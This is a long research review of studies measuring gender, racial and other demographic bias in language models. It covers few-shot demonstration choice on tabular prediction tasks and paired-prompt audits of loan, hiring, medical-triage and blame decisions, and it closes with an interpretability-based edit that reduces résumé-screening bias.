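A perfect predictor would have a selection-rate gap of 50 points between men and women on this test set. GPT-4's gap was larger than that with no demonstrations and smaller with 16 or 32. *DecodingTrust* treats the shrinking gaps as greater fairness with some loss of accuracy. The fall in the equalized-odds difference is better evidence of an improvement than the fall in the selection-rate gap, because a perfect predictor would have an equalized-odds difference of zero.

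### Choosing ten examples

A prompt in which every man is rich is unlikely outside an experiment. Aguirre, Sasse and colleagues (2023), in *Selecting Shots for Demographic Fairness in Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models*, compared more ordinary ways of choosing demonstrations. They used 12 models and three tasks: deciding whether a post is toxic, naming a person's occupation from a biography, and judging whether a tweet is happy or sad. They compared accuracy by the race of the people targeted in the posts, the gender of the people in the biographies, and whether the tweets were in African-American or Standard American English.

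Apart from a zero-shot baseline, every prompt held ten demonstrations. The researchers picked them at random, by similarity to the new text, for diversity (one from each of ten clusters of texts), from the same group as the new case, or in a representative mix of groups. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines how many of a model's answers for a category are right with how many of the true cases it finds. The gap is the largest difference in true-positive rates between groups. The averages across the 12 models were:

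| Demonstrations | Posts: F1 | Posts: gap | Biographies: F1 | Biographies: gap | Tweets: F1 | Tweets: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 13.4 | 38.8 | 5.2 | 39.6 | 3.4 |
| Random | 49.6 | 21.1 | 66.0 | 11.8 | 42.9 | 2.9 |
| Similar | 52.1 | 22.5 | 62.3 | 9.2 | 50.9 | 2.3 |
| Diverse | 46.3 | 22.7 | 66.1 | 11.6 | 43.9 | 3.3 |
| Same group | 49.2 | 20.0 | 65.8 | 10.8 | 43.2 | 5.4 |
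| Representative | 50.6 | 17.8 | 64.4 | 10.4 | 43.0 | 3.2 |

Adding random demonstrations improved performance about 70% of the time but made fairness worse about 60% of the time. Part of the 60% figure is an artifact, because a model that fails at a task tends to fail equally for everyone. With random demonstrations, the 20-billion-parameter model UL2 scored an F1 of only 2.5 on the biographies and had no gap between groups. Several other models performed nearly as badly without demonstrations, so the zero-shot average overstates how fair the models are.

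The pattern persists when the weak models are left out. Aguirre and colleagues name text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5, Flan-UL2 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model as the best performers. Random demonstrations widened the gap in 8 of the 12 pairings of these four models with the three tasks, though sometimes only slightly.

The researchers expected demonstrations from the same group as the person being classified to help. For example, a model would read biographies of women before classifying a woman's. They report that this strategy was the least successful overall, but the averages are less clear. It had the largest gap only on the tweets and did slightly better than random selection on the other two tasks. Combining it with the search for diverse examples often improved both performance and fairness, but combining it with selection by similarity often reduced performance sharply. This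 drop is odd because about 80% of the examples chosen for similarity already came from the same group.

No strategy was the fairest on every task or for every model, but the choice can matter a great deal for a single system. On the toxic posts, the Llama 2 chat model had a gap of 6.7 points with same-group demonstrations and 50.8 with diverse ones. Its F1 was about 59 in both cases, so a developer who looked only at performance would have had no reason to prefer either prompt.

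### Changing only the sex in the examples

Hu and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion: that demonstrations from the disadvantaged group make a model fairer without lowering its accuracy. They tested five models on the Adult data and on records of credit card customers in Taiwan, where the task is to predict a missed payment. For GPT-3.5 on the Adult data, the results with eight demonstrations, half of them high earners, were:

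| Demonstrations | Accuracy | Selection-rate ratio, women to men | Equalized-odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Half women, half men | 73.1% | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| All women | 73.3% | 0.68 | 0.19 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from including any demonstrations at all. Without them, GPT-3.5 predicted high incomes for 38% of the men and 15% of the women, although half of each group actually had high incomes. Adding demonstrations raised both rates, with a larger increase for women.

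The further increase from 0.65 to 0.68 is weak evidence for using only female demonstrations. Each few-shot figure is an average over five random draws of demonstrations. The all-female prompt beat the mixed one by less than 0.004 in three draws and by 0.06 and 0.08 in the other two, which account for almost all of the difference. The paper gives a standard error of 0.008 for the all-female ratio, but calculating it from the five published values gives about 0.018.

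Demonstrations did not always make other models fairer. Without them, Claude 3 Sonnet had a ratio of 0.89 on the Adult data. With four demonstrations, the ratio fell to 0.80 for a mixed prompt and 0.73 for an all-female one, while accuracy rose from 66% to 74% and 75%, respectively.

A prompt about eight women differs from a prompt about eight men in more than sex, since the women may have other jobs or work fewer hours. To separate these influences, Hu and colleagues kept the demonstrations and changed only the stated sex. They did this with one set of eight women and one set of eight men. The number of people, out of 256 of each sex, for whom GPT-3.5 then predicted a high income was:

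| Demonstrations | Men | Women | Ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight women | 129 | 92 | 0.71 | 74.8% |
| The same women, relabelled as men | 142 | 84 | 0.59 | 76.2% |
| Eight men | 106 | 54 | 0.51 | 71.5% |
| The same men, relabelled as women | 105 | 62 | 0.59 | 70.9% |

Relabelling the women in the demonstrations as men cut the ratio from 0.71 to 0.59, and the opposite change raised it from 0.51 to 0.59. The stated sex therefore explains roughly half of the difference between the all-female and all-male prompts, and the other details in the records explain the rest. This comparison is the closest in these studies to a paired prompt, and it shows that a demographic cue about people in the demonstrations, whose outcomes are already given, can change predictions about someone else.

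The relabelling may not have made the model worse. After the women in the examples were relabelled as men, GPT-3.5's correct predictions rose from 194 to 200 for women and from 189 to 190 for men. It identified one fewer high-earning woman, but misclassified seven fewer low-earning women as high earners. The equalized-odds difference still rose from 0.16 to 0.27, because the model now produced many more false positives for men than for women.

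The test used only one draw of each set. The edit may also have produced contradictory examples, because the Adult data list relationships such as "Husband" or "Wife", and a person relabelled as male could still be listed as a wife.

Hu and colleagues also tried to find better demonstrations by search, in three steps:

1. Divide the training records into four groups by sex and income, sort each group into eight clusters, and keep the five records nearest the center of each cluster. This leaves 160 candidates.
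2. Repeatedly draw sets of demonstrations from the candidates and test them on 60 other people. Score each set on both accuracy and equalized odds, and make records with high scores more likely to appear in later draws.
3. Rank the candidates by their average score and use the best ones.

With eight examples of women chosen this way, GPT-3.5 reached 77.9% accuracy and a selection-rate ratio of 0.89, compared with 73.4% and 0.77 with a mixed set.

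### A comparison with conventional classifiers

A search like this needs labelled records, and anyone who has them could train an ordinary classifier instead. Aguirre and colleagues say of their own experiment that a developer with hundreds or thousands of examples should train a model. Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, also found that GPT-3.5 usually had larger gaps between groups than two conventional methods, a random forest and a small neural network. Demonstrations reduced GPT-3.5's gaps only moderately.

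Removing sex from the Adult records reduced GPT-3.5's zero-shot selection-rate gap only from 40 points to 29. The remaining fields include marital status, occupation and relationship, which can reveal a person's sex or differ between men and women for other reasons.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, made the most thorough comparison. Each of their six tasks paired a dataset with one characteristic: Adult with sex or race, Credit (the Taiwanese records) with sex or age, and Compas with sex or race. Compas contains records of criminal defendants, and the task is to predict whether they will reoffend. They gave GPT-4o-mini 16 demonstrations, chosen by eight methods that included those of Hu and colleagues. They compared it with four conventional classifiers combined with eight methods of correcting bias, which alter the training data, the training process or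 the finished predictions.

Some of their results for income and sex were:

| System | Accuracy | Selection-rate gap | True-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no demonstrations | 76.8% | 26.2 | 17.9 |
| Random demonstrations | 77.5% | 14.5 | 7.9 |
| Balanced by sex and income | 78.0% | 15.6 | 9.6 |
| All women, half with high incomes | 77.1% | 15.2 | 7.6 |
| Conventional classifiers, no correction | 84.9% | 18.1 | 9.6 |
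| Conventional classifiers, average of eight corrections | 83.4% | 10.8 | 9.3 |

Hu and colleagues found that few-shot prompting improved on zero-shot on the Adult data, and this result holds here with a different model and a more realistic test set. Their finding that choosing demonstrations by sex helps does not hold, since random demonstrations reduced both gaps about as much. The conventional classifiers were much more accurate than the language model, but their selection-rate gap was smaller only after correction.

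Across all six tasks, the corrected classifiers had gaps 48% to 60% smaller than the language-model methods, depending on the measure, and their accuracy was 11% higher in relative terms. They were significantly fairer in 13 of 18 comparisons. A large share of the fairness advantage comes from one task, predicting reoffending, with gaps measured between racial groups. On that task, the language-model methods had an average true-positive-rate gap of 49 points, against 9 for the corrected classifiers. Without that task, the overall reduction in this gap would be about 35% instead of 60%.

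The effects of balanced demonstrations also varied widely by task. They reduced the selection-rate gap between men and women in the reoffending data from 23.6 points to 1.5. They reduced the gap between racial groups in the same data only from 60.8 points to 55.1, and they increased the gap between age groups in the credit data from 1.8 points to 6.7.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on the full training sets, in most cases after correcting the data for bias. This reduced the gaps by 42% to 54% compared with few-shot prompting and raised accuracy by 11%. But the fine-tuned models were not significantly fairer than the conventional classifiers in any of the 18 comparisons. Fine-tuning took about an hour and cost about eight dollars for each task and method.

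#### Whether balanced test sets flattered the models

Li and colleagues suggest that earlier results looked better because researchers had tested on artificially balanced sets, such as one in which half of the men and half of the women have high incomes. They ran the same prompts on two samples of 512 people, one from a balanced Adult set and one drawn at random. Averaged over sex and race, the gaps were 36% to 138% larger in the random sample, depending on the measure.

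The selection-rate gap had the largest increase, 138%. Some increase is expected from how selection rates are calculated, because balancing removes the real difference between groups in how common high incomes are. For men and women, the selection-rate gap rose from 7.4 points to 16.2, but the true-positive-rate gap hardly changed (9.3 and 8.9). The balanced set therefore hid a difference in how often the model selects each sex, but not in how often it recognizes high earners.

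The true-positive-rate gap for race also rose, from 9.0 to 17.2 points. This may be mostly noise, because a random sample of 512 probably contains few high earners from the disadvantaged racial group. The measure ignores the sign of the difference, so chance variation makes the gap larger on average. In the main experiment, which used a fifth of the whole dataset as its test set and kept the natural mix of people, the same methods had an average gap of only 7.0 points. These results support the objection to balanced test sets well for demographic parity but poorly for error rates.

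#### Two versions of one condition

Both papers include a condition called S3, in which all the demonstrations come from the disadvantaged group and have the same label, but their S3 results are not safe to compare. Li and colleagues define the label ratio as the share of favorable outcomes, so their S3 prompts contain only women with high incomes or, in the credit data, only women who paid on time.

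Hu and colleagues define their ratio the other way round, as the share of examples in the class coded 0. In their main text, they describe a ratio of 1 as all low-income, but in their appendix they describe it as all high-income women in the Adult data and all women with overdue payments in the credit data. The two papers used opposite prompts for income if the main text is right. If the appendix is right, they used the same kind of prompt for income and opposite ones for credit. This discrepancy doesn't affect the other conditions, in which half of the examples have each label.

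### Newer models

Li and colleagues repeated the Adult tests with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The conventional classifiers kept their advantage, with significantly better results in 46 of 56 comparisons of fairness and performance. The results for race also show how the composition of the demonstrations affected each model's selection-rate gap:

| Demonstrations | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Max-Thinking |
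|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 | 19.3 | 30.5 | 14.9 |
| Random | 14.1 | 12.5 | 12.2 | 13.0 |
| Balanced by race and income | 17.4 | 14.0 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| All from the disadvantaged group, half with high incomes | 17.2 | 14.7 | 15.2 | 22.8 |

Random demonstrations gave the smallest gap in all four models, and higher accuracy than the two designed prompts, which used either balanced demonstrations or only ones from the disadvantaged group. For GPT-5 and Qwen3, the designed prompts were worse than no demonstrations. But they gave a smaller true-positive-rate gap than random demonstrations did. For GPT-5, that gap was 18.9 points with random demonstrations, 10.7 with balanced ones and 9.4 with the disadvantaged group only.

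The income labels probably explain this disagreement between the measures. Most people in the Adult data have low incomes, so a random set of demonstrations contains mostly low earners. A set in which half have high incomes may lead the model to predict high incomes too often. It then correctly identifies more of the high earners in every group, which narrows the true-positive-rate gap, but it also makes more mistakes overall. When a designer balances a prompt by both race and income, the change in the income labels may matter more than the change in racial mix.

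*How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) tests much smaller models, including VaultGemma-1B, which was trained with a technique that limits how much it can retain from any single piece of training text. On the Adult data, VaultGemma-1B and similar models trained without the technique performed at chance level when given no demonstrations, and had almost no racial gap. Demonstrations made all of them more accurate but introduced a gap in each. This need not contradict the results for GPT-3.5, because a model that is guessing tends to do equally badly for every group. The gap depended more on how the researchers selected the demonstrations than on which model they used.

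*Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection* (2025) tests three ways of selecting few-shot examples for models that interpret medical images: random, similarity-based and cluster-based. It reports that all three have limitations in making diagnosis fair.

*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) aims to make the choice of examples less important by changing the model, in this case a network that does in-context learning on tables instead of text. During training, a second component learns to predict each person's group from the network's internal state, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make that prediction harder. On 120 tasks built from US census survey data, the resulting models came closer to demographic parity, equal true-positive rates and equalized odds, with competitive accuracy. The experiments used a deliberately small network,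 and how well the method works in larger ones is still unknown.

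## The same case with a different person: loans, hiring and medical care

Paired prompts, unlike comparisons based on census records, give the model the same loan application, résumé or medical case with a different person in it. Researchers have run such tests on dozens of models since 2023. In some tests the models favored White people and men, and in others they favored women and racial minorities.

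### Seventy yes-or-no decisions

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, tested Claude 2.0, a model made by their own company, Anthropic. They wanted to cover many kinds of decisions, including some that nobody had yet handed to a language model, so they had a model write the cases:

1. The model listed 96 decision topics.
2. For each topic, it wrote a paragraph about a person, with blanks for age, race and gender, that ended in a yes-or-no question. "Yes" had to be the good outcome for that person.
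3. The researchers read all 96 templates and kept 70. They dropped any that mentioned children, for example, because the blanks could produce "a 90-year-old child".
4. They filled the blanks with every combination of nine ages from 20 to 100, three genders and five racial groups, which gave 9,450 prompts. In another version they stated the age but replaced race and gender with a name, such as "Jalen Washington".

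In one template, an accountant has excellent references but little experience, and the question is whether a firm should offer them a job. Other templates concern mortgages, work visas, parole, organ transplants and whether to go on a date.

The researchers recorded the probability that Claude gave to each answer and converted it to log-odds:

$$y = \log \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{no})}$$

They then fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates the average effect of each characteristic while letting the effect vary between questions. For person $i$ in question $q$, it can be written as

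$$y_{iq} = (\beta_0 + u_{0q}) + \sum_k (\beta_k + u_{kq})\, x_{ik} + \varepsilon_{iq}$$

Each $x_{ik}$ records one characteristic, for example 1 if the person is Black and 0 if not. The coefficient $\beta_k$ is the average effect of that characteristic over all 70 questions, $u_{kq}$ is how far its effect on question $q$ departs from that average, and $\varepsilon_{iq}$ is the remaining error. $\beta_0$ describes the reference person, a White man aged 60.

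The discrimination score for a group is its coefficient $\beta_k$. A score of 0 means that Claude treats the group like the reference person. If the reference person has a 50% chance of a yes, a score of +1 means that someone in the group has a 73% chance. If the reference person has a 90% chance, the same score means a 96% chance for the group. Log-odds therefore reveal a preference that would barely show in the probabilities when almost everyone gets a yes, but a score alone doesn't show how many decisions would change.

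Claude 2.0 was more likely to answer yes for women, nonbinary people and every non-White group than for the White man. It was less likely to answer yes for people over 60 than for younger people. When the prompts used names instead of stating race and gender, the differences by race and gender were much smaller, and the difference for Black people was no longer statistically significant.

Some of the age effect may be legitimate, because the questions include military enlistment, adoption and organ transplants. But the scores for older people were negative or neutral on almost every question, so these few cases can't account for the pattern.

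Rewriting the prompts in six other styles changed the size of the effects but not their direction. Emotional language ("I really just want to make the right call here") made them larger, and a formal bulleted list made them smaller.

Adding instructions lowered the average score much more. One of the most effective stated that discrimination was illegal, and another asked Claude to decide as if it had seen a version of the profile without the person's protected characteristics. Either one reduced the average score to about 0.15, which would raise a 50% chance of a yes to about 54%. The new decisions still had a correlation of about 0.92 with the original ones, which Tamkin and colleagues take as a sign that the instructions did not distort the decisions much. The correlation is weak evidence that the decisions were good, since the questions have no correct answers and much of the correlation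 probably comes from differences between the 70 scenarios.

### Prices, salaries and election chances

In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) asked GPT-4 for a number instead of a yes or no. They asked what a user should offer a named person for a bicycle, a car or a house, and what starting salary to propose. They also asked how likely the person was to win a chess match or an election, and how early a team would pick the person in a sports draft.

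The researchers chose 40 names that Americans strongly associate with one race and gender. They wrote each prompt at three levels of detail. For the bicycle, the first version gives only the seller's name, the second adds the make, model and year, and the third also gives an estimated value of $500. They ran each of the 42 prompts 100 times with each name and collected 168,000 answers.

GPT-4 generally gave worse numbers for names associated with Black people or with women, and the worst for Black women's names. For example, it suggested a lower opening offer for the bicycle or the car when the seller had a Black name. Five other models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, gave similar results. The only consistent exception was basketball, where GPT-4 favored Black athletes.

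Descriptive detail reduced the gaps in some prompts and widened them in others. In the house prompts, it created a racial gap that was absent from the version with the least detail. Some of GPT-4's answers included an explicit assumption that the White seller lived in a neighborhood with higher prices per square foot. Adding an estimated value for the house made the offers almost identical for every group, and adding a relevant number removed the gap in most of the other scenarios too.

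These prompts make stereotypes unusually likely to affect the answer. They tell the model that no more data are available and ask for its best guess, and the chess prompt forbids it to answer 0.5. In the version with the least detail, only the name distinguishes one seller from another. A user who looks up the car's value first would probably get much the same advice about any seller.

The choice of surnames also weakens the racial comparison, though not the gender one. Every Black-associated first name came with "Washington" and every White-associated one with "Becker", so an effect of either surname would look like an effect of race. The researchers show that the gap did not come from a few unusual first names, but that check can't separate the effect of race from that of a surname the whole group shares.

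### Ratings of applicants for teaching jobs

In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) had eleven models rate candidates for teaching jobs. The models slightly favored women and non-White applicants. The researchers obtained real applications to a large Texas school district through a public records request and used the 801 that had both a résumé and a video interview, according to an earlier version of the study, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*.

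They first computed the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by another's. American regulators treat a ratio of 80% or lower as a warning sign. The ratios for GPT-3.5 were too imprecise to support a conclusion, and a gap could have reflected real differences in qualifications.

The researchers therefore made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. They changed the name, title and pronouns, and drew a new college at random from three in Texas. They also removed details that might contradict the new identity, such as mentions of a husband or wife. Each model received the résumé and the interview transcript, wrote a summary and rated the candidate from 1 to 5.

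According to the study's supplement, the differences in average rating would change hiring rates by a few percentage points. The change was largest when only candidates with the top rating were hired. With GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interview, told the model to follow federal guidance on discrimination, or moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia. Knowledge at Wharton, published by the business school where one of the researchers works, warns against treating the reversal as a fix, since it may be an overcorrection from training meant to reduce bias.

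Like other paired tests, this one does not measure effects that come from the rest of the application. When the researchers removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender from the original applications, the adverse impact ratios hardly changed. A simple classifier could still predict both from what remained.

### Choosing between two people

In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, Rozado (2026) asked 20 models to choose between two people in a range of scenarios. In 12 of them, the person chosen gets something good, such as a promotion, a mortgage or a place at an elite university. In another 12, the person chosen suffers a harm such as a layoff, an eviction or a deportation.

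Each person came with a document written by another model, such as an op-ed or a manager's report. Every pair appeared twice, the second time with the gender labels swapped, so a better document helped men and women equally.

| Scenario | Women picked | Men picked |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome, gender stated | 56.4% | 43.6% |
| Good outcome, names only | 54.1% | 45.9% |
| Bad outcome, gender stated | 48.7% | 51.3% |

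The models significantly favored women in ten of the twelve scenarios with good outcomes. The exceptions were the two medical ones, about urgent treatment and an organ transplant. Among the bad outcomes, the only significant difference was that the models blamed men more often for a relationship conflict.

Race had much less effect. Across all models, White candidates were chosen slightly less often for good outcomes, but this difference disappeared when the prompt gave only names.

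#### The candidate listed first

The order of the candidates mattered at least as much as their gender. In the good-outcome scenarios, the models picked the first person in the prompt 57.2% of the time. Many but not all models had this preference, and it was weak or absent for bad outcomes. An employer who lists applicants alphabetically could end up favoring people whose surnames begin with A.

The order preference can't explain the preference for women, because each swap of labels moved the woman from one position to the other. But the documents seem to have kept their places, so if the better documents happened to come first, that could look like an order effect. This is unlikely to explain the 7-point excess, because the scenarios used 600 pairs of documents. With that many pairs, chance would typically shift the share by only about 2 points, even if every model saw the same pairs and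 always agreed.

In Zhao and colleagues' few-shot tests, GPT-3 tended to choose the last label in the prompt, so the favored position varies by task. Rozado recommends repeating each decision with the candidates in random order and averaging the results.

### Why the results conflict

The age of the model explains part of the conflict. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models to decide whether to arrange a phone screen, given a candidate profile and a real job posting. They used 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the candidate had a Black or White name. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, approved a phone screen for only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine significantly favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed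 no clear difference.

The results for gender followed the same pattern. GPT-3.5 favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of twelve later models favored women, by up to 5.80 points.

| Test | What the models produced | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | Yes-or-no decisions | Favored non-White people | Favored women |
| Salinas and colleagues | Prices, salaries, chances | Disfavored Black names | Disfavored women |
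| Gaebler and colleagues | Ratings of single applicants | Slightly favored minorities | Slightly favored women |
| Rozado | Choices between two people | Little or no difference | Favored women for good outcomes |
| Gao and colleagues, 2023 model | Yes-or-no decisions | Favored White names | Favored men |
| Gao and colleagues, later models | Yes-or-no decisions | Favored Black names or neither | Favored women or neither |

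A single model from 2023 is weak evidence for a general change over time. Claude 2.0, also from 2023, already favored women and non-White people, while GPT-4o, from 2024, still gave worse numbers for Black names in the advice prompts. Results differed even for GPT-3.5, which favored White names in two studies but rated minority applicants higher for the teaching jobs in another. An update may be part of the reason, since Gaebler and colleagues used a version from January 2024 and Gao and colleagues date theirs to May 2023.

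The task probably matters as well. When a model estimates a price or a chance of winning, it can draw on patterns in its training text, including real gaps in pay and wealth. Whether someone should get a job or a loan looks more like a test of fairness, which alignment training is more likely to have covered. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that this training may have overgeneralized from examples meant to counter racism and sexism, or that the people who rated answers during training had different preferences from the average American. Gaebler and colleagues also suspect training meant to correct bias. None of these studies compares a model before and after alignment training, so its role remains a hypothesis.

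Mortgage decisions don't fit the distinction between estimates and decisions. Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* reproduces the abstract of a study by Bowen and colleagues, who changed the race and credit score in real loan applications. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical ones. Claude 2.0 generally favored Black applicants, including on loan questions, but those questions used short, invented descriptions rather than real applications.

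The form of the answer can also make a preference look larger or smaller. A slight preference for women will change few of a model's ratings on a five-point scale, but it can decide every choice between two nearly equal people. Rozado cites an earlier experiment in which models favored women's résumés when comparing pairs but rated men's and women's résumés almost equally when they saw each one alone.

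Finally, averages for race and gender can hide effects on specific combinations of the two, such as Black men. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a study by An and colleagues (2025) in which five models favored women but disadvantaged Black men with the same qualifications. In research from the University of Washington (2024), three models that ranked real résumés never favored a Black man's name over a White man's. Tamkin and colleagues' regression has no term for combinations of race and gender.

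### Checking that a test can detect bias

Some audits that found no bias may have been unable to detect it. An earlier audit by Veldanda and colleagues found no racial or gender bias, but Salinas and colleagues suggest that its yes-or-no answers were too coarse to reveal it. Gao and colleagues did find gaps with yes-or-no answers, so a large enough sample seems to overcome this problem.

*Minimal But Conditional* (2026), a résumé audit posted in July, adds a positive control, meaning a condition in which the answer should change. It tested three current models on candidates who differed in quality, and the models told them apart. It then tried to provoke bias by making the candidates weaker, relaxing the instructions and adding the "culture fit" language that employers use. The effects of race and gender stayed very small throughout.

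The models preferred candidates who seemed more experienced, but most of this preference, which could look like age bias, was an artifact of how the résumés were built. A modest effect remained when the prompt was casual. The one model with publicly available weights also reacted to a few explicit signs of minority status.

The positive control shows that the test can detect some effects, but not that it can detect a small one. Differences in quality are probably much easier to detect than a 2-point gap between names. GPT-3.5 gave the two names different answers in 5.8% of pairs. At that rate, with 500 pairs instead of 24,024, the margin of error would be about 2.1 points, and the gap of 2.12 points would barely count as detected. A stricter control would give some candidates a slight disadvantage, such as a few months less experience, and check whether the test detects it.

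### Emergency patients

Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, gave nine models 500 invented emergency cases. Each case appeared once with no social details and 23 times with a label, such as Black, unhoused, high-income or transgender. The models answered four questions about each version: whether the case was urgent, which further tests to order, whether to admit the patient, and whether to order a mental health assessment. This produced 432,000 answers.

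The labels had the largest effect on mental health assessments. GPT-4o was 73.3% more likely to recommend one for unhoused patients than for patients with no label, and 40.6% more likely for transgender men. The differences in urgency were much smaller. With all the models combined, cases were 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points more likely to be called urgent in the groups with significant increases, which included Black, Native American and unhoused patients.

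The final version, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, covered 1,000 cases, 32 patient backgrounds and more than 1.7 million answers, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). Half of the cases were real, as AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI* reports. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times more often for some LGBTQIA+ groups, and advanced imaging more often for high-income patients. These patterns remained after corrections for the number of comparisons.

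#### Which differences could be justified

The difference in CT scans by patient income is the hardest to defend, because income doesn't change what a scan would show. Doctors may take cost into account in practice, but the question in these cases was what care the patient needed.

**Housing and admission.** One model, Phi-3.5-mini, recommended more intensive care for unhoused patients, scoring 13.6% higher on the treatment question. A doctor could have good reason to keep a patient in hospital who has nowhere to recover and may not be able to return if the condition gets worse. Some increase in admissions is therefore defensible, but the results don't show whether the model recommended the extra admissions in the right cases.

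**Identity and mental health.** Some of these groups have higher rates of depression, so the label gives some information about risk. A modest difference in risk can cause a large difference in recommendations if the model recommends an assessment whenever the risk passes a threshold. But a patient's sexual orientation is a poor reason for a mental health assessment when the complaint is a sprained ankle. According to the summary of the final version, neither clinical reasoning nor established guidelines supported the differences.

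Race can be relevant to a few diagnoses, but the cases already included vital signs and examination findings, which are much better guides to urgency. If the models are making an error, it would move Black patients forward in line and others back.

Comparing labeled cases with unlabeled ones may exaggerate the effect of belonging to a group, because when a case note mentions that a patient is bisexual, a reader may assume that the writer thought it relevant. Comparing the label with another unusual but medically irrelevant detail would help separate the effect of the group from the effect of mentioning it, much as Yang and colleagues compared changes of gender with paraphrases.

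The statistical tests in the 2024 version also treated matched cases as independent samples, which makes small differences harder to detect. The seven models with no significant differences in urgency may still have had small ones.

Models from other countries have similar problems. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that Qwen suggested women needed less pain medication and recommended more transfers for uninsured patients.

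### Blame for the same misconduct

Models also favor women when judging bad behavior. For *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) built GAMA-Bench, which has 1,298 scenarios in which a user describes doing something wrong and asks whether it was reasonable. In one, the user runs a small beekeeping operation with a partner and diverts money meant for winter sugar.

Language models wrote the scenarios without genders, and other models checked them for hidden hints of gender. Only then did the researchers add "I am a man" or "I am a woman". Ten models answered both versions. One of the ten, Gemini 3 Pro, also scored all the answers on six measures, including harsh wording, sympathy and whether the answer put all the blame on the user. The shares of answers that put all the blame on the user were, for four of the models:

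| Model | Relationships: men | Relationships: women | Public conflicts: men | Public conflicts: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2% | 67.9% | 78.2% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.9% | 66.6% | 61.4% | 51.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.2% | 61.0% | 71.4% | 66.1% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 95.7% | 88.2% | 84.3% | 82.5% |

Across all ten models, the average gap was 23 points in relationship conflicts and 6 points in public ones, such as taking credit for a colleague's work. In the relationship prompts, the man has a girlfriend and the woman has a boyfriend, so part of the larger gap may come from the gender of the person harmed. The public prompts change only the user's gender, so they give a cleaner estimate of its effect.

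The gap in full blame was 19 points for minor violence and 21 to 26 points for financial control, invasion of privacy, emotional blackmail and interference with a career. Men's aggression tends to cause more serious injuries, which might justify a gap, but this can't explain why the gap was smallest for minor violence, where physical danger was most relevant.

The paired answers show a double standard, but they don't show which answer is right. All the scenarios describe clear misconduct, so full blame may often be correct. Where it is, the models are too lenient with women rather than too harsh on men.

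The scoring model could have had its own gender bias, since an answer often reveals whether the user is a man or a woman. When GPT-5.4 replaced Gemini 3 Pro as the scorer, 97.5% of the gaps kept the same direction, but both models could share a bias. More convincingly, three people compared 200 pairs of answers with the user's gender hidden, and their majority judgment agreed with the scoring model 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the measure.

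In tests on smaller Qwen3 models, versions trained to follow instructions were often harsher on men than the base model was, which fits the suspicion that alignment training contributes to the asymmetry. Larger models had wider gaps on some measures, and having the model reason before answering did not reliably reduce them.

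## Résumé screening with realistic job details, and edits inside the model

Most of the hiring tests so far included little information about the employer. A real company's prompt would probably describe the firm, its culture and how few applicants it can interview. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added such details to a résumé test in which seven models had shown little bias. The models then favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men, by up to 12 percentage points, although every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. In four of the models, the researchers removed most of the gap by changing the activations, which are the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes text.

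### Adding a company to the prompt

The test uses up to 120 real résumés from people in information technology. Each résumé appears in four versions, with a name and pronouns that suggest a Black man, a Black woman, a White man or a White woman, and the model decides whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt contains one of four anti-bias instructions. The shortest is a reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another, taken from Tamkin and colleagues, forbids discrimination both for and against historically disadvantaged groups.

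With these simple prompts, the racial gap in interview rates, averaged over the four instructions, was at most 2 points in every model. GPT-4o already favored women by almost 4 points, but the other gender gaps were about 1 point or less.

The realistic prompts name a company and include a long passage about its culture from its public careers page. The table gives the racial gap for four open-weight models. A positive number means the model favors Black candidates, and the last column shows the result of the internal edit.

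| Model | Simple prompt | With Meta's details | With Meta's details and the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.4 | 2.1 | −0.5 |

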